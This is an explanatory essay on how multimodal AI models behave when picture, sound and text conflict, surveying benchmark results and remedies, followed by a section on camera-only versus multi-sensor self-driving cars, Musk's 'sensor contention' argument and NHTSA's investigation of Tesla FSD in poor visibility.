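| Model | Asked about the picture | Asked about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 → 95.3 | 60.4 → 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 → 91.9 | 57.2 → 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 → 94.1 | 59.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 → 83.7 | 57.4 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 → 58.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 → 36.1 | 36.1 → 18.5 |
| ChatBridge | 51.6 → 54.7 | 41.6 → 7.1 |
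| PandaGPT | 28.8 → 29.8 | 13.1 → 1.2 |

Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lose between 18 and 21 percentage points on both questions, so each stream interferes with the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT keep their visual scores but fall to 4% and 1% on sound, although PandaGPT's sound score was already low.

Scores on clips with matching sound overstate how well these models recognize sounds. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sound with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni still gave the correct label 54.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% with the sound present. (These figures follow their tables; their text gives 46.6% as the score with silence.) It scored 33.7% with the picture blacked out and the sound intact, but only 25.2% on mismatched clips. This is catastrophic fusion, because the model did worse with sound and a conflicting picture than with sound alone.

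A false caption lowered scores more than a false soundtrack did. With a line such as "Video_caption: Vehicle." placed before the question, Qwen2.5-Omni's scores fell to 37.8% for the picture and 12.0% for the sound. Chen and colleagues connect this with their finding that text tokens receive 81% of the model's attention. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text includes the question and the answer options, which the model has to read anyway.

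Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, tested a subtler conflict. They took 39 videos of several instruments playing together, muted one instrument, told the model that some sound was missing, and asked whether it could hear the muted one. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 68.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 9.6%. There were only 73 questions, and the right answer was always "no". A model that always said "no" would have scored 100%, so the test can't distinguish careful listening from a habit of saying yes or no.

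Ma and Lin's design avoids that problem. They take two clips that give different answers to one question, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and test all four combinations of picture and sound. For each combination they compute a margin m, the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If the first letter stands for the picture, the second for the sound, c for cello and t for trumpet, then the effects of sound and picture are

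$$E_{\text{sound}} = \tfrac12\,[\,m_{cc}-m_{ct}+m_{tc}-m_{tt}\,], \qquad E_{\text{picture}} = \tfrac12\,[\,m_{cc}-m_{tc}+m_{ct}-m_{tt}\,]$$

For a question about sound, the picture's share, |E_picture| / (|E_sound| + |E_picture|), should be zero. Suppose the margin is 3 when a cello is both seen and heard, −3 when it is neither seen nor heard, and 0 when it is only seen or only heard. Each effect is then 3, and the picture's share is one half. Ma and Lin found a share of roughly one half in models built on Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o 2.6. Further training with a second model as judge, meant to encourage the use of both streams, increased the picture's effect.

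### Speech against a written transcript

A model might follow the wrong source only because it processes audio poorly. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, separates this from a preference for text. Each of his 57,602 test items pairs a recorded sentence with a transcript that differs in one detail, for instance "five cats" where the speaker says "three cats". In the prompt, he warns the model that the transcript may be wrong and tells it to answer from the recording. For comparison, he replaces the recording with a correct transcript and keeps the same warning, so the model has to choose between two texts.

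Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time when it conflicted with speech and 1.6% when it conflicted with text. GPT-4o did so 23.2% and 0.9% of the time. Two smaller open models followed it more often when it conflicted with speech, Ultravox 48.8% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 63.2%.

Errors in understanding the speech explain some of this gap. With speech alone, GPT-4o chose the wrong one of two answers 7.3% of the time. If those errors were unlucky guesses, it was guessing on about 15% of the recordings, and following the transcript is sensible in those cases. The same calculation gives under 6% for Gemini. Both models still follow the transcript more often than these guessing rates, and much more often than in the test with two texts. Billa's main conclusion therefore holds, but the gap is smaller than his headline ratios of 10 and 26 suggest.

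The preference also depends on the language. Gemini followed the false text 8.1% of the time in English and 31.8% in Chinese, and GPT-4o did so 11.3% and 42.8% of the time. Qwen2-Audio followed it more often in English than in Chinese, so an English test can underestimate or overestimate the problem in another language.

### The same evidence in a different order

Multiplying likelihoods gives the same result whichever reading comes first, but a language model's answer can depend on the order because each token can use only the tokens before it. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an attachment (an image or recording) and a contradictory description, told them to answer from the attachment, and changed only the order of the two. The table shows the percentage of cases in which six models chose the attachment's answer on one image dataset and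 one speech dataset.

| Model | Attachment alone | Attachment, then false text | False text, then attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (images) | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Idefics3-8B (images) | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| Pixtral-12B (images) | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (speech) | 98.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (speech) | 99.4 | 42.7 | 53.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (speech) | 97.9 | 27.3 | 53.3 |

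Putting the attachment last raised the score in all twelve comparisons, which include a second dataset of each kind, by 9.8 to 28.1 points. When the text was unrelated rather than false, the order changed the score by at most 5.8 points. Telling the vision models to prioritise the image in a conflict didn't remove the order effect. These are small open models, and Li and colleagues don't establish what causes the effect.

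An earlier study, *Words or Vision*, found the opposite, that models rely more on the text when the image comes last. But in that study, the instructions and a warning about the text moved along with the text. Li and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the same 807 examples. Putting the image last lowered the score by 28.6 points under the original layout, but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions and warning stayed at the front. A published figure for "text bias" may therefore partly reflect where the researchers put their instructions.

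### Three sources and no instruction

All of these experiments tell the model which source to use, but *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not. Each of its 8,000 test cases combines an image, a sound and a text that indicate three different things, such as a dog, a cat and a sheep, followed by a neutral question, in this case about which animal is involved. The image is either a photograph or a written sentence on a white background, and the sound is either a real recording or a spoken sentence. These variations separate a preference for vision from a preference for direct evidence over statements.

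Piao and colleagues tested five models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Qwen3-Omni-30B, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested each model on four combinations of image and sound, and following the image alone was the most common response in 18 of the 20 results. The models generally relied more on photographs than on images of text, but more on spoken sentences than on recordings of the thing itself. The researchers suggest that this reflects how developers train the encoders, since many audio encoders are first trained to recognise speech.

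*Tri-PvP* and MMA-Bench both test Qwen2.5-Omni. In MMA-Bench, false captions hurt its performance more than false sounds did, while in *Tri-PvP* photographs usually prevailed over the text. "Text dominance" and "vision dominance" therefore vary with the question and the layout, rather than being fixed properties of a model. When all three sources were statements, Gemma 4 followed the image 76% of the time when it came first and 17% when it was in the middle.

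*Tri-PvP* also counts neutral answers, in which the model points out the conflict, lists all three sources without choosing, or declines to answer. The table covers cases where all three sources were statements, since neutral answers were most common there. The last three columns are percentages of the neutral answers, and one answer can count in more than one column.

| Model | Neutral answers (%) | Names the conflict | Lists all three | Declines or asks |
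|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.1 | 76 | 72 | 84 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.6 | 48 | 32 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6 | 61 | 84 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.2 | 22 | 71 | 26 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 1.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash named the conflict in about 7% of these cases and almost never declined. Neutral answers were even rarer with a real photograph and a real recording. Qwen2.5-Omni gave them 8.6% of the time and Gemma 4 gave them 0.7% of the time, averaged over every order of the sources.

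Qwen2.5-Omni has the best score here, but it isn't the most capable of the five models, and it declined in about half of the all-statement cases. Every case in *Tri-PvP* contains a conflict, so the test can't show whether the model declined because it recognised the conflict or whether it often declines this kind of input even without one.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, or from commercial models that their makers have since replaced. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears to be the newest flagship model with published scores on conflicts between sound, pictures and text. Its conflict tasks have a right answer that the model can work out. In one, a video shows what caused an event while a confident voice blames something else.

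Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 65% and 90% on the four groups of conflict tasks. On the whole benchmark, which also includes tasks that combine sources without conflict, it scored 73.2%, compared with 88.6% for people and 44.0% for Qwen3-Omni, the best open model. This was a small improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 71.0%. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 23.1%. Another Gemini model generated the test material, which may have raised the Gemini models' scores.

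Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86–95% of failures to a model relying on one source and ignoring the contradictory evidence. People shown a McGurk video often hear a blend of the two signals, but these models' answers mostly reflect only one.

A 2.5-generation model scores 25% on MMA-Bench and 71% on *C³PO*, so the result depends heavily on the test. Neither score is strong evidence of how models released after Gemini 3.1 Pro would perform.

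### Seeing the conflict without mentioning it

In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), 13 models rejected false claims about an image 85.3% of the time when asked about them directly. When the same kind of claim accompanied a task, they got 32.5% of the tasks wrong. In nearly three quarters of those errors, the model had rejected the claim when asked directly, so misperceiving the image can't be the main cause.

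*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap with text alone, using pairs of incompatible instructions. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of direct checks but only 22% of ordinary answers. Another 36% of ordinary answers mentioned some tension, and the remaining 42% mentioned none.

Even when asked directly, models often miss conflicts that are harder to spot. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to the scene in photographs. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a conflict in 35.2% of the altered photographs and GPT-4o mini in 13.9%.

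### A late commitment around layer 25

In the workshop paper *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that such a gap could arise because the network detects the conflict in its middle layers, then overrides it near the end with an answer it was already biased toward.

One study tested VideoLLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no questions about sound and video. It used the logit lens, which decodes each layer's internal state as if it were the final one, to find where the model's answer becomes fixed. On 1,281 conflicting clips, the top prediction stopped changing at about layer 25.5, close to the end of the network. A second experiment switched off attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) one at a time in layers 14 to 27. Removing any one of 21 heads, clustered in layers 15 to 18, increased the number of failed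 answers.

The timing fits the proposal, but several things weaken it:

- They give no layer for clips in which sound and video agree. If the model also settles at layer 25 on those, the late commitment has nothing to do with conflict.
- They tested the heads on 100 clips and counted a head as important if removing it changed the failure rate by one percentage point, which is a single clip.
- A failure meant not matching the expected "Yes" or "No" exactly, so badly formatted answers may count as well as wrong ones.
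- Nobody has yet intervened between the two groups of layers to see whether the answer changes. Sudheer and colleagues call their evidence correlational and propose damping layers 20 to 24 as a test.

Piao and colleagues also found signs of a preference much earlier. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a layer's internal state which source the model would follow, and most did better than chance within the first two layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4. This is compatible with the logit lens result, because the logit lens detects when the final word becomes readable, and a preference can shape that word long before then. But it means the late layer is probably not where the model selects a source.

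The behavioural result in the workshop paper is more solid. Sudheer and colleagues fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2 in three ways, including placing each sound token next to its video frame and blanking one stream at random. The share of "yes" answers moved from 56% to 35%, while accuracy stayed between 49% and 50%, which is chance. Aligning the streams in time changed how often the model answered "yes" without training it to compare them.

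### Remedies

The most effective remedy is training on contradictory examples. Sensor dropout doesn't supply any, since a blank stream can't conflict with the other one. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 13,000 clips, most of them with swapped sound, using the same two questions as in their test. On mismatched clips, the model's score for sound rose from 25.2% to 79.8% and its score for the picture from 58.7% to 94.4%. Part of the improvement came from practice with the same kind of question, because the score for sound on matched clips also rose, from 46.6% to 88.1%. But the drop in the sound score caused by a mismatch shrank from 21 points to 8.

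The tuned model also resisted false captions when asked about the picture (91.9%, up from 37.8%), though its training had included none. When asked about the sound, it reached only 28.6%. On a separate test of whether sound and video match, it scored 49.6% both before and after tuning. It had learned to follow the source named in the question but still couldn't detect whether the two sources agreed.

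Ma and Lin trained a model on all four combinations of picture and sound, labeling each by the source the question named. For questions about sound, every picture therefore appeared equally often with each answer, so the picture alone didn't help predict the answer. This training reduced the picture's share of the effect by 59.9%, and answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. The model had followed the sound less than 50% of the time before, so it probably still follows the picture in more than a third of conflicts.

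Ye and colleagues instead reward a 3-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the reasoning of a separate model that receives only the audio. Its average score on questions about musical performances rose from 55.0% to 79.5%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The questions mostly use ordinary clips, so the gain doesn't measure how the model behaves when sound and picture conflict.

Changing the prompt is easier, but the results are hard to predict. In Billa's tests on English and Japanese, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 19.0% of the time with the standard warning. Telling it that the transcript was deliberately corrupted lowered the rate to 3.8%, and telling it to completely ignore the transcript lowered it to 7.9%. Asking it to write down what it heard before answering raised the rate to 33%. Telling the model that the transcript is corrupted also works only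 if the user already knows which source is bad.

In *MM-SystemOneBias*, telling the model to look at the image first reduced its error rate from 27.6% to 19.7% when it had rejected the false claim in the direct check. When it had not rejected the claim, the error rate fell only slightly, from 59.3% to 58.5%.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) writes a traditional fusion rule entirely into a prompt. One step produces a report on the image with a confidence out of 10. An "arbiter" then uses the report over contradictory text if the confidence is above 7, and falls back on the text if it is below 4. The rule works only if the stated confidence reflects how accurate the report is.

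Piao and colleagues changed the decoding step instead. For each candidate token they compute one score z from all the inputs and another from the sound and question alone, then use

$$z = 1.5\,z_{\text{sound}} - 0.5\,z_{\text{all}}$$

which penalises tokens that the model favours mainly because of the image or text. When all three sources were statements, Gemma 4 followed the image alone 38.8% of the time instead of 74.9%, and neutral answers rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. Its score on an ordinary benchmark fell by one point. But it followed the text more often, by up to 13.5 points in one condition, and each answer needs extra computation.

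### What the right answer is

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when sources conflict, so the same behaviour can pass one test and fail another. MMA-Bench and Billa's test require the model to follow the source that the question names. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), the image always prevails over text. In *MMPCBench* (2026), neither source takes precedence, and the model should criticise the flawed input. *Tri-PvP* counts a neutral answer as correct because nothing in its cases makes one source more reliable than another.

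When the user names a source, following it seems right. In the request to schedule a meeting "based on the manager's recording", the model should use the recording's time of 9 a.m. and mention that the user wrote 8, because the user may be about to miss the meeting or may have attached an old recording.

If nobody has named a source, the sources may not conflict. A photograph of a cat and a recording of a dog can both be accurate if they come from two animals, and "there's a cat in the picture and a dog barking" is a better answer than either animal alone. Asking the user is better when only one answer can be right and the model is about to act on it, for instance by sending an invitation to twenty people. Li and colleagues suggest checking before such an action by swapping the order of the sources and asking the model again. If the answer changes, the system can flag the disagreement. The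 check misses any conflict in which the model picks the same side both times.

Asking too often also causes problems. Suppose 2% of requests contain a conflict, and a model flags 60% of those and 5% of the requests in which the sources agree. About four out of five of its warnings would then be false, and users would soon ignore them. A test made up only of conflicts, like *Tri-PvP*, can measure how often a model catches conflicts but not how often it raises false alarms.

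## Whether adding sensors makes a self-driving car safer

Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla's use only cameras. In August 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that the extra sensors make a car more dangerous because of "sensor contention". "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, in a post quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025).

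The post leaves most of its argument unstated, but the full version would be roughly as follows. Every added sensor makes its own errors, so it will sometimes contradict a camera that is right. The software then needs a rule for choosing between them, and any such rule relies on assumptions that tend to fail in unusual conditions, which is when sensors disagree most. A wrong choice can make the car brake hard in fast traffic for no reason, or drive on towards a real obstacle. If the camera is already very good, the second sensor corrects few mistakes, and the wrong choices may do more harm than the corrections prevent.

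Suppose a car is approaching a highway bridge. Its radar has poor vertical resolution, so it can't distinguish the bridge from a truck stopped underneath, while the camera software detects an empty road. Braking for every such radar return risks a rear-end collision, but ignoring them all means the radar won't help when there is a truck. Catastrophic fusion, in which combining sensors gives worse results than using one alone, does happen, so engineers can't dismiss on principle the argument that adding sensors can make a car less safe.

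Musk had made the same case privately in May 2021, when Tesla began removing radar from its cars. He told Electrek's editor that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He also wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. Electrek overstates this as proof that he lied in 2025. His two claims are consistent, because a finer radar could distinguish the bridge from the truck. But they don't support a general case against lidar and radar. Electrek also says that high-resolution radars already existed in 2021 and that Waymo's cars now carry six.

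Musk also offered evidence of sensor contention, falsely writing that it is "why Waymos can't drive on highways". Waymo was already testing on highways at the time, without a driver according to Electrek, or with an employee behind the wheel according to Landymore, in *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety*. Waymo did not yet sell highway rides, but that was poor evidence of sensor contention, because Tesla's camera-only robotaxis didn't use highways without an employee supervising either. Musk was also wrong that Waymos stop working in any heavy precipitation, since Electrek includes a video of one driving itself through heavy rain.

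### Cost, data and simplicity

Tesla has other arguments for using cameras alone. At a company event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, pointed out that people drive by sight and that road signs and traffic lights are made to be seen. He called lidar a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress". In January 2026, his successor, Ashok Elluswamy, described self-driving as an AI problem and not a sensor problem, according to Cryptopolitan's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras-only approach, pushes for higher safety standards* (2026).

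Cost also matters, because cheaper cars make a larger fleet possible, and a larger fleet records more rare events. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. By then, Tesla had collected data from over a billion miles of driving and Waymo from about 10 million. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would appear about once in Waymo's records and 100 times in Tesla's. But more data doesn't help when the cameras miss something entirely, since a network can't learn to detect a pedestrian from images that contain no trace of her.

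A larger fleet could also prevent more crashes than a smaller one, even if each of its cars is less safe. For example, a fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers over ten billion miles prevents more crashes than one that crashes 90% less often over one billion.

Musk favors simplicity and often says that "the best part is no part". By leaving out lidar, Tesla avoids a part that could break or slip out of alignment. Even a small misalignment can cancel much of the benefit of a second sensor.

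In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, responded to the cost argument against lidar. Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware, and he said each one had cut the price drastically. He argued that anyone who rejects lidar because of today's price is basing that decision on "a number that has a fairly short shelf life" (Electrek, 2026).

### Waymo's answer

In the same talk, reported in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, Dolgov conceded that people can drive with just their eyes and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching or assisting human drivers. But he argued that a driverless car should be much safer than a human, and that "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

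Suppose that out of every 10,000 hazards, glare, dust or darkness hides one from the cameras, and software mistakes make the car miss another ten. Better software can reduce the misses from 11 towards one, but not below one. If a second sensor detects nine in ten of the hidden hazards, that minimum falls to one in 100,000. This calculation leaves out the second sensor's false alarms, which are Musk's concern.

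Dolgov gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar detected a pedestrian when the cameras could barely detect anything. This disproves Musk's claim that lidar works badly in dust if he meant that it always does, but one encounter doesn't show how often lidar detects a hazard that cameras would miss. Thicker dust can make lidar fail too, as it did in Stanley's desert race.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that better AI can't fully make up for inadequate sensing. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

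Dolgov says that Waymo uses a separate processing system for each kind of sensor and then fuses the results. The later software may therefore be able to detect a contradiction, but it still needs a way to resolve it. In a post summarised by TecnoAndroid about lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles, Thirumalai warns against using one network to turn raw pixels into steering commands, because engineers may be unable to find out why it chose a manoeuvre. The warning applies equally to a network that fuses several sensors.

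Waymo treats its detailed maps much like another sensor. Musk objects that a car relying on a map will fail if the road has changed. An out-of-date map can contradict every working sensor at once, but it is fairly clear how to resolve this contention, because current readings should usually override an old record of a lane or a kerb.

### Two systems that can each drive

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has a third design, which it calls True Redundancy. One system uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings and should be able to drive the car without the other. The software combines the two models only after each is built.

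Using two separate sensor systems is attractive partly because testing each one separately takes less driving than testing them together. Suppose each system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours of driving without such a mistake would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If the mistakes are independent, both systems make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate by driving the combined system would take about 300 million hours.

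As with voting, this works only if the mistakes are independent. If one mistake in a hundred has a shared cause, such as an error in a map that both systems use, the two systems fail together about once in a million hours.

Mobileye's separation of the two systems doesn't resolve Musk's question of which sensor to trust, either. If the camera system detects a clear road and the other system detects a truck, the car still needs a rule for whether to brake. But engineers get a record of both systems' complete, contradictory conclusions, which they can inspect after a near miss and use to correct the rule.

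### Why free information can still do harm

There is a theorem about whether more information can make a decision worse. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who reasons correctly with it. Let x be the state of the road, a an action, U(a, x) the value of taking that action in that state, and z the new sensor's reading. All the probabilities already take the camera into account. Then

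$$\sum_z P(z)\,\max_a \sum_x P(x\mid z)\,U(a,x)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_x P(x)\,U(a,x)$$

On the left, the car can choose a different action for each reading, while on the right it has to choose one action without the reading. Choosing the same action for every reading would give the value on the right, so the left side can't be smaller.

The proof uses the same probabilities to choose the action and to average the results. If the software's probabilities differ from the real ones, the guarantee no longer holds, and the car may do worse with the radar even when the software calculates a benefit.

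In an invented example, a car's camera software detects a clear road on 10,000 approaches to bridges, but it has missed a truck on one of them. A collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, so the car should brake if the chance of a truck is above about 1 in 1,000. The car's radar detects 95% of trucks.

| Sensors | Real rate of false radar alarms | Rate the software assumes | Response to an alarm | Total cost |
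|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | None | None | None | 1,000 |
| Camera and radar | 1% | 1% | Brakes | 150 |
| Camera and radar | 20% | 20% | Ignores it | 1,000 |
| Camera and radar | 1% | 20% | Ignores it | 1,000 |
| Camera and radar | 20% | 1% | Brakes | 2,050 |

If the software's model of the radar is correct, even the bad radar does no harm, because the software ignores it. The radar doubles the expected loss only when the software gives its readings far too much weight. Musk's conclusion holds here only if the radar raises false alarms on more than 9.5% of approaches and the software's model uses a lower rate.

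He is right that extra sensors create disagreements, but his second premise, that no dependable rule can settle them, seems too strong in a case like this. A fleet operator can count how often the radar raises an alarm at a bridge that its cars then pass safely, and adjust the rule for that bridge. Misses are much harder to measure because the camera rarely overlooks a truck.

When sensors disagree, the car can slow down and collect more readings before deciding which one to trust. Reducing its speed by 20% shortens its braking distance by 36%.

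Even without radar, a car's sensor data can conflict. Images from overlapping cameras can disagree, as can successive frames from one camera. In the fatal Uber crash, most changes in how the system classified the pedestrian came from successive lidar readings, not from conflicting data between sensors.

Musk's third premise is that resolving sensor disagreements wrongly does more harm than the added information does good. This has to be measured, because the theorem can't decide it when sensors aren't free and a trained network doesn't reason perfectly with its inputs. The critics of his post also missed this. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replied that fusion gives "a better estimate than any individual sensor can produce on its own". That is true when the error models are correct, but catastrophic fusion shows that it isn't true in general.

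### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A camera-only car can avoid many crashes in poor visibility by slowing down or handing over to a driver, but only if its software detects that the cameras are failing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, detects such failures.

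NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after four crashes. By the time it upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

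Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting for part of the period.

A second kind of sensor could help with this problem. If a radar tracks a car ahead and the camera software detects nothing, the contradiction is evidence that the camera is failing, even before anyone knows which sensor is right. Musk treats disagreement purely as a drawback, but here it could provide the missing warning. It is unclear whether Tesla's old radar would have given a usable warning in these nine cases, since its false returns were Musk's reason for removing it.

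In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, one of which concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) calls the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but doesn't disclose its contents. In *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Electrek guesses, based largely on the document's title, that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss.

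Another NHTSA request was for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras. These could be better evidence than the crashes because they might compare similar cars with and without radar. The agency also asked how Tesla had reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and how many more detections were missed as a result. A camera-only car therefore faces the same compromise between misses and false alarms as the car at the bridge.

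Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the visibility tests, to 23 September. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. A timeline to October 2026 in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists no recall resulting from the investigation. Outsiders can check very little of this because, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents NHTSA had posted by the time of the upgrade were redacted or were requests for redaction.

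The findings are good evidence that a camera-only system can fail to detect when its cameras can't see. They are much weaker evidence that radar would make Tesla's cars safer, because the investigation has a count of nine crashes but no crash rate or comparison group.

### What crash figures can't separate

Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that Tesla claims FSD is ten times safer than human drivers and that US senators have asked for proof. Even if the figure is right, it measures the car and its supervising driver together. If FSD made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrected 99% of them, the car would crash once per million miles, a hundredth as often as the same software and cameras would without a driver.

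Crash rates also depend on where a system drives, so a difference between two systems' rates may have nothing to do with their sensors. Suppose two systems each have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets. If one does 80% of its driving on highways and the rest on city streets, it has 1.6 crashes per million miles overall. If the other drives only on city streets, it has 4.

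Comparing only cars without a supervisor removes one of these problems, but Tesla has little such driving to compare. In August 2026 Carscoops put the totals at 220 million miles for Waymo and 380,000 for Tesla. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, we would expect two or three deaths over Waymo's distance and about 0.005 over Tesla's, so a Tesla record with no deaths would show almost nothing about its risk of fatal crashes. Tesla's total should grow faster now, since it began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

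Even with more miles, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of sensors from the effects of other differences between the companies, such as maps, training data, speed and the choice of when not to drive. A lower rate for Waymo would show that its whole service is safer, which is what a passenger needs to know, but it wouldn't show how much of the difference comes from lidar.

Counts of fatal crashes are also weak evidence that adding sensors would make a car safer. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more fatal crashes in the US. A report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, or that another sensor would have prevented it. Autopilot and FSD are also different products.

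Axios reports that Waymo, while training its models, found visibility far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is the company's account of its own tests, and better visibility doesn't necessarily make a car safer. The comparison is fair only if Waymo retrained the versions with fewer sensors as carefully as the full one, because a network trained on several sensors can fail badly without one of them, even when the remaining data are good.

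The most useful figure would be how often lidar and radar change what the car does, and whether for better or worse. Engineers could measure this by replaying recorded drives through the full system and through a camera-only system trained with equal care. If over a million miles the extra sensors prevented two collisions and caused 500 needless hard stops, then with the bridge example's weights, 1,000 units of harm for a collision and 1 for a needless stop, they would prevent 2,000 units of harm and cause 500. The benefit would disappear if they caused 2,000 needless stops.
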